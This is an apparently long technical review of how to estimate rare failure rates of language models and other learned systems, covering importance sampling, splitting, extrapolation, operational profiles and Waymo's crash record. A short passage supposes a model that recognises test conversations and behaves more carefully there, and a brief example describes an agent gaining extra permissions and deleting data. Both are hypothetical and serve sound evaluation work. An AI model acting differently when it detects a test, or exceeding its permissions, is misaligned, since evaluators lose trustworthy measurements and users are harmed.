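Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million but occurs in 1% of answers from the proposal. The tester then needs only 10,000 samples from the proposal to see about 100 failures. If the proposal makes every failing answer exactly 10,000 times as likely, each failure has a weight of 1/10,000, and the estimate is 100/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in a million. This estimate is about as precise as one from 100 million direct samples.

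Real proposals raise the probability of some failing answers more than others. The weight of a text is the product of the ratios p/q for its tokens, so small differences compound. If p is 10% higher than q at each of 50 tokens, the weight is about 117, and one such answer can dominate the estimate.

A proposal that misses a type of failure is more dangerous. Suppose a billing model reveals private account details in one conversation in a million. In a tenth of these cases it prints them in a table, and in the rest it mentions them in a sentence. The proposal produces tables with private details in 1% of answers but leaves the sentences as rare as before. In 10,000 samples, the tester will probably see about 100 of the tables, each with a weight of 1/100,000, and none of the sentences. The estimate is then one in ten million, a tenth of the true rate, yet its calculated error is only about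 10%.

In about one run out of 110, one of the sentences does appear, and its weight of about 1 raises the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate over many runs, so statisticians call the method unbiased. But a tester who runs it once will almost always get an underestimate that looks precise.

### Proposals made from the model itself

For language models, the usual proposal distribution for importance sampling is an altered copy of the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made less safe versions of five open-weight models by shifting their internal activations. They kept each version close enough to the original for the importance weights to stay manageable, then estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each of 313 harmful requests.

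Direct sampling had already shown that one answer per request reveals little. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. The judge, a language model, may have wrongly flagged some of these answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that the model always refuses has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 answers. Importance sampling does not remove this problem, because it estimates how often the judge would flag an answer.

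With 1,000 samples per request, most of Angell and colleagues' estimates were close to those from 10,000 direct samples. Overall, their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. However, the comparison can't go much below a failure probability of one in 10,000, because at that rate 10,000 direct samples contain only one failure on average. It also leaves out the requests for which direct sampling found no failures.

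Some published estimates are far lower. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate is five in a trillion, and for a reworded version it is 1.5 in a thousand. Both may be right, since harmless-looking rewordings often changed the estimates by several powers of ten. But nobody has checked the lower figure, and a proposal that missed the main type of failure could produce a similarly low one. Even if the figure is right, it is little help in predicting how often people who ask for the same thing in other words will get a harmful answer.

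### Checking importance sampling at one in a billion

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested much lower probabilities by choosing events whose true probability could be calculated. Most of the 319 events were a particular token appearing in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. At each step of an ordinary run, the model assigns a probability to the target token coming next. Summing these probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging the sums over many runs, gives a reference value for the event's probability, even if the token never appears. For the rarest events, the error of this value was about 1%.

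For the proposal, Yang and colleagues trained a copy of the model further to make the event more likely. A penalty kept the copy close to the original, and the training procedure strengthened the penalty whenever the importance weights became too uneven. After training, they drew fresh samples from the copy for the estimate.

The test used 50-token texts from the small model GPT-2 and tokens with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. About 1,100 samples were enough to estimate these probabilities to within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while direct sampling would have needed about 92 million. Including training, the method used about 1/950 as much computation as direct sampling.

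The saving in computation was smaller for more complicated events. It was about 11-fold for three given words appearing in any order, which had a probability of 3.7 in a million. For three common words that occur together in 0.7% of texts, using the copy took nearly 150 times as much computation as direct sampling, because training it took far more than generating the few hundred samples it replaced.

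In these tests, the probability of the target token could guide the training directly. Such a good guide is rarely available for real failures. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data. A developer might train the copy to issue delete commands, since every failure of this kind includes one. Many samples would be harmless attempts without the permissions, which wastes computation but does not distort the estimate. If the guide left out one way of deleting data, however, the estimate could be too low, and checking that the observed failures have even weights would not detect the problem.

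Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample rare texts without training a copy of the model. They cut a finished text at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours texts closer to the rare event. They repeat this while varying how strongly the rule favours such texts, then combine the results, a technique known as umbrella sampling. They use it to estimate how often TinyStories-8M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read.

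When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their own events, it was accurate for moderately rare tokens but found no cases when the probability was below about one in 100,000. A series of rewrites can easily miss a small, isolated group of texts.

### Splitting

Splitting breaks a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. Let s be a score for how close an answer is to failure, and let L₁ to L₆ be rising thresholds, with failure at L₆. Then

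P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L₆ | s ≥ L₅)

If each of the six factors is 0.1, the product is one in a million.

The tester might start with 1,000 answers and set L₁ so that the best-scoring 100 pass. The tester replaces the other 900 with copies of those 100, then varies the copies at random while keeping them above the threshold and otherwise typical of the model. The tester repeats this procedure to set L₂ and each later threshold. If the varied copies were fully independent, six stages of 1,000 answers would give a standard error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million answers for the same precision.

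In practice, copies of one survivor tend to stay alike, so the real error is larger. Varying them also takes computation. If none of the early survivors leads towards a particular type of failure, splitting will miss that type, as a bad proposal does.

Much therefore depends on the score. The ideal score for an unfinished answer would be the probability that it ends in failure, but for an answer with no words yet, that is the number the tester wants to estimate. A substitute has to give useful values well before failure occurs. A judge that rates severity on a fine scale can provide one, but a verdict of "safe" or "harmful" has no intermediate values, and neither does a yes-or-no question such as whether an agent has deleted important data.

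*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies splitting to prompt-answer pairs. Its method, RARETRAP, sets each threshold from the scores of the current sample and stops adding thresholds when the next one would reach the failure boundary. It produces examples of increasingly severe behaviour as well as the estimate.

Text is hard to change gradually because changing one word can change the meaning completely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) varies a network's internal activations instead. In its tests, the input is random and the rare event is that a given target token becomes the model's top choice. The score is the target token's lead over the strongest alternative, which is negative until the target becomes the top choice.

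Parulekar and Liu keep the activations realistic by fitting a probability distribution to activations from ordinary inputs. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how good this fit is, and some of the extreme activations may not correspond to any possible text. They therefore describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certification.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

Weighted ensemble sampling applies a similar idea to answers while the model is still writing them. It comes from simulations of molecules, and Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted it as follows:

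1. Start many empty answers with equal weights that add up to 1, and let the model extend each by a few tokens.
2. Sort the partial answers into groups that seem to have different chances of ending in failure.
3. Copy or drop answers at random until the groups are about equal in size, and divide each group's total weight equally among its members.
4. Repeat until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of those that fail.

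Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial answers look risky. The tester replaces them with 500 copies that share their total weight of 0.01, or 0.00002 each. The tester also reduces the other 990 answers to 500, which share the remaining weight of 0.99. If 25 of the risky copies end in failure and none of the other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.00002, or 0.05%.

All the text comes from the original model, and the result is unbiased for any choice of groups, but bad groups make it very imprecise. Liu and colleagues estimated how often TinyStories-33M turns a given opening into a toxic story. When they grouped the partial stories at random, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero. Grouping by a toxicity score throughout was also less precise than direct sampling with the same number of samples, probably because the first few words poorly predict how a story ends. The best version grouped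 stories by the model's internal activations at first and by the toxicity score later, and was about as precise as direct sampling with twice as many samples.

That is a modest gain, and estimates from single runs still varied by more than the probability itself. The average over 40 runs was within about 4% of the reference value of 1.24 in 100,000. But that reference comes from about 13 toxic stories in just over a million direct samples, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. On this opening, the method of Angell and colleagues varied more from run to run than direct sampling would have with the same total number of samples, so its tenfold savings on other tasks evidently do not extend to every task.

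In another experiment, with a different opening, Liu and colleagues drew their samples and then widened the definition of a toxic story, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. They then reused the old samples to estimate the new rate. Three of the four weighted ensemble versions came within about 2% of it. The method of Angell and colleagues gave 12.1 in 100,000, less than half the new rate, because its proposal had concentrated on failures under the original definition and missed others that the wider definition added.

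Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers, at rates from 0.25% to 3.8%. With 1,024 samples per run, estimates from the better version of weighted ensemble were off by 14% to 26%. Failures this common hardly need a special method, since 1,024 direct samples would contain about 3 to 39 of them.

### Extrapolation from ordinary tests

With extrapolation, the tester measures the worst results in an ordinary test and extends their trend, without looking for the rare failures themselves. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with the probability that each request produces a particular harmful output, then forecasts the highest such probability in a much larger set of requests.

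Let Q(n) be the level that one request in n exceeds. For large n, the method assumes that

−ln Q(n) = C / nᵏ

and finds C and k from the ten highest values in the test. Suppose that one request in 100 has a probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in a thousand. Ten times as many requests have halved the exponent, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³. If the trend continues, one request in 10,000 will produce the harmful output at least 3% of the time, and one in 100,000 at least 18% of the time. A test in which even the worst request almost always fails to produce harm can thus be a warning about a larger set.

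The formula comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. The formula fits the tails of many distributions but not all, and ten points are too few to tell reliably whether it applies.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests rather than just the worst ten.

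To save computation, most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. The probability of getting some harmful answer is higher, because a model can phrase the same information in many ways. The forecasts reached at most 1,000 times beyond the test and assumed that new requests would be of the same kind as the old ones.

Angell and colleagues made their own estimates for harmful answers in general, rather than for a fixed sentence. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted the highest risks in the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts different wordings of nearly every request in both parts.

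*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, studied the setting that Parulekar and Liu later adopted, in which a model receives random inputs and rarely ranks the target token first. Direct sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because the estimate is almost always zero in both cases. One of the paper's methods splits each internal activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs, so 10,000 inputs give 100 million combinations.

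The recombination method assumes that the two parts are independent, which isn't generally true in a trained network. Parulekar and Liu found that its estimates were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton also tried importance sampling over inputs, but for the rarest tokens it often found no input that produced the token and gave an estimate of zero.

### Scoring an estimate when the truth is near zero

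To compare these methods, researchers need a score for the distance between an estimate and the truth. Absolute error is useless here. If the true probability is one in a billion, an estimate of zero and an estimate of one in ten million both look almost perfect, although the latter is 100 times too high. Other scores treat mistakes very differently:

| Score | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Estimate of zero |
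|---|---|---|---|
| Relative squared error | 0.81 | 81 | 1 |
| Log error, in powers of ten | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 6.7 | 1.4 | infinite |
| Shifted-power loss, balanced setting | about 3 | about 3 | large but finite |

Relative squared error favors underestimates. A method that always returns zero has an error of 1, far lower than that of a method whose estimates are ten times too high. Yang and colleagues therefore use log error. They report the level that 95% of repeated estimates stay within, rather than an average of squared errors, because a few very large overestimates can dominate the average and a short series of runs may not contain any. With only 128 samples after training, their method's estimates were typically within a factor of 15 of the true probability for GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million.

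Wu and Hilton chose the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalises underestimates more than overestimates. This loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's results using the true probabilities, which are not known in real use. Parulekar and Liu introduced the shifted-power loss, which stays finite without this adjustment and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates.

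How heavily the score penalizes underestimates can change which method does best. Parulekar and Liu compared their splitting method with Wu and Hilton's methods on three tiny models with one, two and four layers. With balanced scoring, splitting did best on two of the models and tied with the recombination method on the other. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did best because it tends to overestimate. A safety auditor may reasonably prefer such a method, but should choose the score before seeing the results.

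### Which probabilities have been checked

| Study | Event | Lowest probability checked | Basis of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A given token appears in a text | about 1 in a billion | The model's own token probabilities |
| Parulekar and Liu | A given token is the top choice | about 1 in a billion | 4.3 billion random inputs, with about 4 cases at the lowest probability |
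| Liu and colleagues | A tiny model writes a toxic story | about 1 in 100,000 | About 13 cases in a million samples |
| Angell and colleagues | A model answers a request harmfully | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 case in 10,000 samples |

Researchers have checked estimates near one in a billion only for single tokens in small models. For harmful answers from safety-trained models, the checks stop at about one in 10,000, where a single observed case is compatible with true rates from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The figure of five in a trillion for Phi-4 is model-based because it depends on a proposal that nobody has checked at that level. Forecasts by Jones and colleagues' method are also model-based when they cover more requests than the team tested.

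Direct sampling and BEAVER require fewer assumptions. If 10,000 direct samples for a request contain no failures, they support an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on its failure rate, and BEAVER can sometimes prove a bound for very short answers. A developer who wants to claim a much lower rate for longer answers could build two proposals in different ways and compare their estimates. At least one estimate is unreliable if they differ by more than their calculated errors, but even if they agree, both may have missed the same type of failure.

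## From test results to failure rates in use

A confidence bound on the failure rate applies to the population of demands that the tester sampled. To apply it to next month's customers, the tester must assume that they will make the same mix of demands with the same wording, that they will use the same version of the system, and that the system behaves the same way outside a test. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the oracle is accurate and the arithmetic is correct.

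### Fault-finding tests and representative tests

Many tests are not meant to resemble real use. A developer looking for faults picks difficult or suspicious demands because these are the most likely to reveal something to repair. Zhao compares this to driving lessons, in which an instructor makes the learner repeat the hardest manoeuvres. A representative test is more like the driving exam, which should resemble ordinary driving because it is used to decide whether the learner passes. Most benchmarks for language models are closer to fault-finding tests than to representative ones.

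A successful search for faults may do little for reliability. Adams's 1984 study of IBM software found faults that each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. A search might find dozens of these, and repairing them would make almost no difference to any one customer. A representative test would probably miss them all, but its estimate of the failure rate would be almost as accurate. The supplier has more reason to care about them, since one such fault causes about 20 failures a year across 100,000 installations.

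Fault-finding tests can still contribute to an estimate if the tester knows how often each kind of demand occurs in use. Suppose the billing company tests 500 conversations of each of its four kinds of dispute:

| Kind of dispute | Share in use | Failures in 500 tests | Contribution to the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate charge | 70% | 5 | 0.70% |
| Price rise after a discount ended | 28% | 10 | 0.56% |
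| Refund owed on a closed account | 1.5% | 100 | 0.30% |
| Charge in a foreign currency | 0.5% | 200 | 0.20% |

The model fails in almost 16% of the test conversations, but the weighted estimate for real use is 1.8%. This estimate is slightly less precise than one from 2,000 random conversations would be, because fewer of the tests concern the common disputes. But the company learns far more about how the model handles foreign currency, which would come up in only about ten of 2,000 random conversations.

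*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar method for classifiers. The tester favours images that the network is likely to get wrong, then corrects for this bias. No correction can account for a kind of demand that the test left out.

### The effect of the mix

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave four language models two reading tests. One asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the other has multiple-choice questions written for high schools. GPT-4o answered 90.9% of the first kind correctly and 55.2% of the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. The success rate that users get depends on how often they ask each kind:

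| Mix of questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% yes-or-no, 10% high-school | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 10% yes-or-no, 90% high-school | 58.8% | 84.6% |

GPT-4o has about a 26% chance of answering ten questions in a row correctly with the first mix and about a 0.5% chance with the second. The two models are almost equally reliable for one group of users but differ greatly for the other, so a single ranking would mislead at least one of the groups.

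The 55.2% figure is better treated as an illustration than as a fact about GPT-4o, because the paper reports the model's results inconsistently elsewhere. In the text, GPT-4o ranks above Claude Haiku 3.5 on the high-school questions, but in the table of scores it is 31 points below.

Data on the real mix of tasks is hard to obtain. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage data, so they weighted each test by its number of questions, which gave reading 85% of the total weight and coding 15%. They present these weights as a stand-in, and the weights reflect only how many questions the benchmark designers wrote. A company can do better with its own logs, but Zhao warns that these have gaps too. Rare groups of customers leave few records, privacy rules limit what the company may keep, and the users who send feedback are not a random sample.

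### Intervals for what the assessor does not know

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues designed HIP-LLM (Hierarchical Imprecise Probability for Large Language Models) for assessors who are unsure about both the mix of tasks and the prior. The method divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. The success rates within a domain share a prior, so results in one subdomain also shift the estimates for the others, especially those with few results. The method then multiplies each subdomain's success rate by its share of use and adds up the products.

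The assessor gives a range of priors instead of choosing one. In a simplified version with a single kind of task, suppose that a model fails 3 of 10 tests and that the assessor accepts every Beta(a, b) prior with a and b between 1 and 3. The estimated failure rate is (a + 3)/(a + b + 10), which ranges from 29% to 43%. With 30 failures in 100 tests, the range shrinks to 30% to 32%. If the range stays wide, the assessor knows that the conclusion depends on opinion and that more testing would help.

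HIP-LLM can treat the mix as fixed or as uncertain. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, extend the method with a simple interval for each share. If m of M logged demands are of one kind, the expected share lies between

m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s)

where s is the weight of the prior, measured in demands. Suppose that s is 2 and that 2 of 10 logged questions are high-school questions. Their expected share is then between 17% and 33%, and GPT-4o's success rate is between 79% and 85%. With 20 such questions in a log of 100, the share is between 20% and 22%.

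These ranges reflect differences between priors but not sampling error. For 2 out of 10, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 3% to 56%.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated 1,900 tasks for a system with a true success rate of 58.6%, then took the mix of tasks from the sizes of the datasets. HIP-LLM's central estimates ranged only from 57.1% to 57.5% across all its priors, which excluded the true rate. Simpler methods with a single prior gave 90% intervals of roughly 55% to 59%, which contained the true rate because they allowed for sampling error. HIP-LLM also provides such intervals, and users should report those rather than the range of central estimates.

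HIP-LLM assumes that every task starts in a new chat with no memory of earlier tasks. It therefore does not apply to an agent whose saved notes can carry a mistake from one task into later ones.

### Three models and a vote

Tunctürk and colleagues used their extension to test the common belief that several AI agents working together are more reliable than one. The task was to read a saved European Chemicals Agency web page and list the hazard statements for a substance. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list matched. Three models each read the pages of nine substances ten times, and a majority vote decided which statements to keep.

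| System | Failed runs | Estimated failure rate, each run counted | Estimated failure rate, each substance counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% | 0.4–33.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% | 11.9–41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% | 32.7–56.4% |
| Majority vote | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% | 0.4–32.2% |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by single models, so it was much more reliable than the weakest model. But it did no better than GPT-5-mini alone, which never failed. A vote can even be worse than its best member. On substances with several hazard statements, Gemini failed in about 10% of runs and Qwen in 43%. If those failures were independent, and both models made the same mistake whenever they failed together, they would outvote a perfect third model about 4% of the time. In the experiment they never failed together, although we would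 expect about three such runs if their failures were independent.

The software that combines the answers can fail too. If it fails with probability v, and the models cause a wrong vote with probability w, the whole system fails with probability

v + (1 − v)w

Adding more models can lower w but does not change v. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that at v = 5% the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini. The one failure they observed involved the combining step. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree, and one of them had left out a statement.

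All of this is based on nine substances, which the researchers did not choose at random. They warn that the ten runs on one substance are not independent, so the effective sample size is somewhere between 9 and 267. In the last column of the table, each substance counts once, according to how most of its runs turned out. The ranges for the vote and for GPT-5-mini are then practically identical, so the study can't show which is more reliable. The assumed mix, in which 80% of demands are for substances with several statements, did not come from usage records.

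### Different wordings of one demand

An operational profile usually records how often each kind of demand occurs, but not every way a customer might phrase it. A calculator can ignore the spaces in "17 + 25", but a language model may handle one wording of a request well and another badly. Zhao cites an experiment by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

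To take account of this, Zhao adds a second distribution, K(x | d), for how often users express demand d in the form x. The failure probability for the demand is then

F(d) = Σ K(x | d) · F(x), summed over all forms x

Suppose that 95% of customers describe a duplicate charge in standard wording, for which the model fails 1% of the time, and 5% write in a dialect for which it fails 30% of the time. The failure probability for this demand is about 2.5%, but a test that uses only the standard wording would give an estimate of 1%.

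It is difficult to estimate how often each wording or format occurs in use. A tester can easily generate a hundred paraphrases with another language model, but they may be unlike anything customers write, and some may change the meaning of the request. Sclar and colleagues showed that format can matter greatly, but their result doesn't show that users often choose formats that work badly. If the tester samples real messages at random, the sample already includes the variation in wording and format, so adding a separate allowance for it would count it twice.

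Dong and colleagues apply the same idea to images. They estimate the proportion of small changes to an image that cause an error, then weight it by how often similar images occur in use. A proof of local robustness gives only a yes or no, whereas this method gives a failure probability even for a network that is not perfectly robust anywhere, as is true of most networks in use.

### Changes that void an estimate

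An estimate applies only to the version of the service that the company froze for the test. That version includes the model, its instructions, the way the service picks tokens, and the rules that decide which model receives a request. Zhao cites a study by Lingjiao Chen and colleagues that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT a few months apart.

| Change | What to do with the estimate |
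|---|---|
| New weights, or routing to a different model | Discard the measured failure rates and test again |
| New instructions, documents, filters or token settings | Discard and test again, unless the change provably can't affect the answers |
| A different mix of familiar demands | Keep the rate for each kind of demand and recalculate the total |
| A new kind of demand, language or tool | Test it before making any claim that includes it |
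| A new definition of failure or a new judge | Grade the stored answers again |

The third row is a good reason to report results for each kind of demand. If foreign-currency disputes grow from 0.5% to 5% of the billing company's conversations, and the share of duplicate charges falls by the same amount, the company's estimated failure rate rises from 1.8% to 3.5%. The company can quickly calculate this from the results it already has and see that its claim of 2.5% no longer holds.

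A new model can also invalidate the judge's error rates. Zhao discusses a comparison by Lexin Zhou and colleagues in which models trained to follow instructions were correct more often than earlier ones. But they also declined fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers, some of which human readers overlooked. A judge that caught 90% of the old model's failures may catch a smaller share of the new model's.

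The company doesn't always know that something has changed. Tunctürk and colleagues accessed GPT-5-mini and Gemini through general model names that did not specify a dated version, so either provider could have replaced its model without their noticing. Users of such a service need a way to check that it still runs the model that passed the test.

### When a model can recognise a test

Even a test with the right version and the right mix may contain clues that real conversations lack, such as an invented company name or a customer who explains the problem unusually neatly. If the model behaves more carefully when it detects such clues, the test will underestimate the failure rate.

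Suppose that a model recognises 80% of test conversations and fails in 0.5% of those, but fails in 4% of all others. The measured rate is

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.2%

although customers, whose conversations never look like tests, meet a failure rate of 4%. A larger test would only produce a tighter interval around 1.2%. Importance sampling and the other methods for rare failures would not help either, because they estimate the model's behaviour on the test prompts.

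The most direct check is to grade a random sample of real conversations with the same oracle. In a sample of 1,000, the company should expect about 12 failures if the test was right and about 40 if it was not. A gap could also mean that the operational profile was wrong, so the company should compare conversations of the same kind. The company could also replay recorded requests through the model, which works well for single questions. In longer conversations, however, the customer's second message responds to the old version's reply and may make no sense after a different one.

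### What driverless miles have shown

Self-driving cars provide the largest public record of a learned system's failures in use. In 2016, RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had about 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For a rate of λ deaths per mile, the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence, with miles in place of demands, gives

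n = 3.0/λ = 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

which is the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the study. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. The same formula gives only 3.9 million miles for injuries, but the cars would have to cover that distance without a single one, including those that other drivers cause.

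Showing that the cars are better than people takes longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20% improvement in the death rate would take 5 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance, and cars that are 20% safer about 43. The upper 95% limit for a count of 43 is about 43 + 1.645 × √43, or 54, so the improvement is only just detectable. The paper criticises this calculation for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The approximation is fairly good with 43 deaths but would be poor with two or three.

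In 2016, these distances seemed out of reach. Fortune (2016) quotes Susan Paddock, a RAND statistician, as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. By June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It publishes this comparison with human drivers:

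| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. An exact 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between about 85% and 99% if the benchmark is right. Results for single cities can be much less certain. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two on average over the same distance, with roughly a 15% chance of none.

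The human benchmark is the main source of doubt. It comes from police reports, which miss many crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves motorways out of the human figures. Its cars use only roads that it has mapped in advance, a limitation that analysts raise in Quartz (2026).

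The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, independently studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that the robotaxis had the higher rate in Austin. The study and Waymo's table cover different dates and types of crash, so their figures of 68% and 82% do not contradict each other.

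The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have had crashes causing injury less often than people driving on the same kinds of city street, but it is much weaker for deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so at most about 3 of the crashes in the last row were fatal, apart from any for which it could not yet obtain the police report. If none were fatal, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate that RAND used but below the 2024 American rate of 1.20. A single fatal crash would raise the bound to about 1.75, and Waymo would then need around 400 million miles in total to bring it below 1.20.

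A large fall in serious crashes makes a fall in deaths likely, but this is an inference from how the two are related, and the death count alone does not establish it. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes deaths on motorways and country roads.

RAND's formula also assumes that the system doesn't change. Waymo updated its software and entered new cities during the several years in which it accumulated its miles, so its record covers a series of versions. The record is good evidence about how the company has managed those changes, but a future update could still make the cars worse. Waymo treats the crash record as a retrospective check and decides whether a version is ready using a separate safety case, a structured argument from many kinds of evidence. Phil Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, called the RAND paper dated in *Autonomous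 Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers. He said that later work had explored many limits to such a calculation.

### Whether statistics are enough

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that data alone cannot establish a model's reliability, however much there is. Infinitely many models fit any set of observations and disagree about the next observation, so every prediction also depends on assumptions. Established sciences need only a few assumptions, which hold across many phenomena, and they usually state where a theory applies in terms of measurable quantities.

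A deep neural network has no such short list of assumptions. Its predictions can depend on details of its training, even on its random initial weights, and nobody has found simple rules for which details matter. Scorzato concludes that a model must be interpretable before people can properly assess its reliability, because they need to understand its assumptions. He argues that success on a test set can't replace this understanding, because it is evidence about future performance only if the distribution of the data stays much the same.

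Zhao, by contrast, holds that a language model is still software and that the classical concepts still apply. Language models make it harder to work out which inputs cause failures and how often those inputs will arrive, but Zhao thinks this calls for more careful modelling rather than a new meaning of reliability.

Zhao and Scorzato agree that a larger sample can't repair an unrepresentative profile or a biased judge. They differ over whether an assessor has to understand the system, and Scorzato's conclusion on this point is too strong. If a company draws 299 conversations at random from this month's records and a frozen model handles all of them correctly, the 1% bound holds for this month's conversations. The calculation assumes random sampling and a sound oracle, but nothing about how the network works or what the distribution looks like. Insurers similarly estimate accident rates for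 human drivers without a theory of how each driver thinks.

Scorzato's objection is much stronger when conditions change. Waymo's 92 million miles in Phoenix provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. An engineer can calculate how far a car slides on ice because the relevant physics is known and applies on any road, but nobody can tell from a vision network's weights whether it will recognise a pedestrian in a blizzard, so Waymo has to collect new evidence. For a language model, it is harder still to know when conditions have changed, because no one can list the features of a conversation that affect its behaviour.

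Scorzato makes an exception for systems whose outputs someone can check independently, such as a model that proposes candidate drugs for a laboratory to test, because the reliability of the result then depends on the check. A billing model that answers customers directly has no such check, so its developer has to rely on the profile staying stable or notice quickly when it changes.

Zhao's position also needs evidence it does not yet have. The way to test the classical approach is to predict a failure rate for a stated group of users, let them use the service, and compare the prediction with the observed rate. Zhao recommends this test but acknowledges that the proposed framework for language models has not yet been tested this way as a whole.

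## Whether the same test gives the same result twice

In the billing example, a test of 1,500 conversations produced 27 serious failures, just few enough to support the company's claim. If the company repeats the test with the same conversations and the same frozen version, it may count 24 failures or 31, and 31 would be too many to support the claim.

Much of this variation is deliberate, because a language model usually picks its tokens at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, its answers often vary because computers round numbers and the rounding can differ between runs.

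An agent's surroundings can also change between runs. A website may load slowly, a search may return new results, or a database may still contain bookings from the previous run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary software, also examines ambiguous instructions. If a user asks for a tidy folder, an agent might sort the files in one run and delete half of them in the next. Restoring the folder before each run would not prevent this, but a clearer instruction might.

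### From a rounding error to a different answer

Because computers round after each addition, a sum can depend on the order of the additions, especially when the number format keeps few digits. Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. BF16 has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1, because each addition rounds back down to 1.

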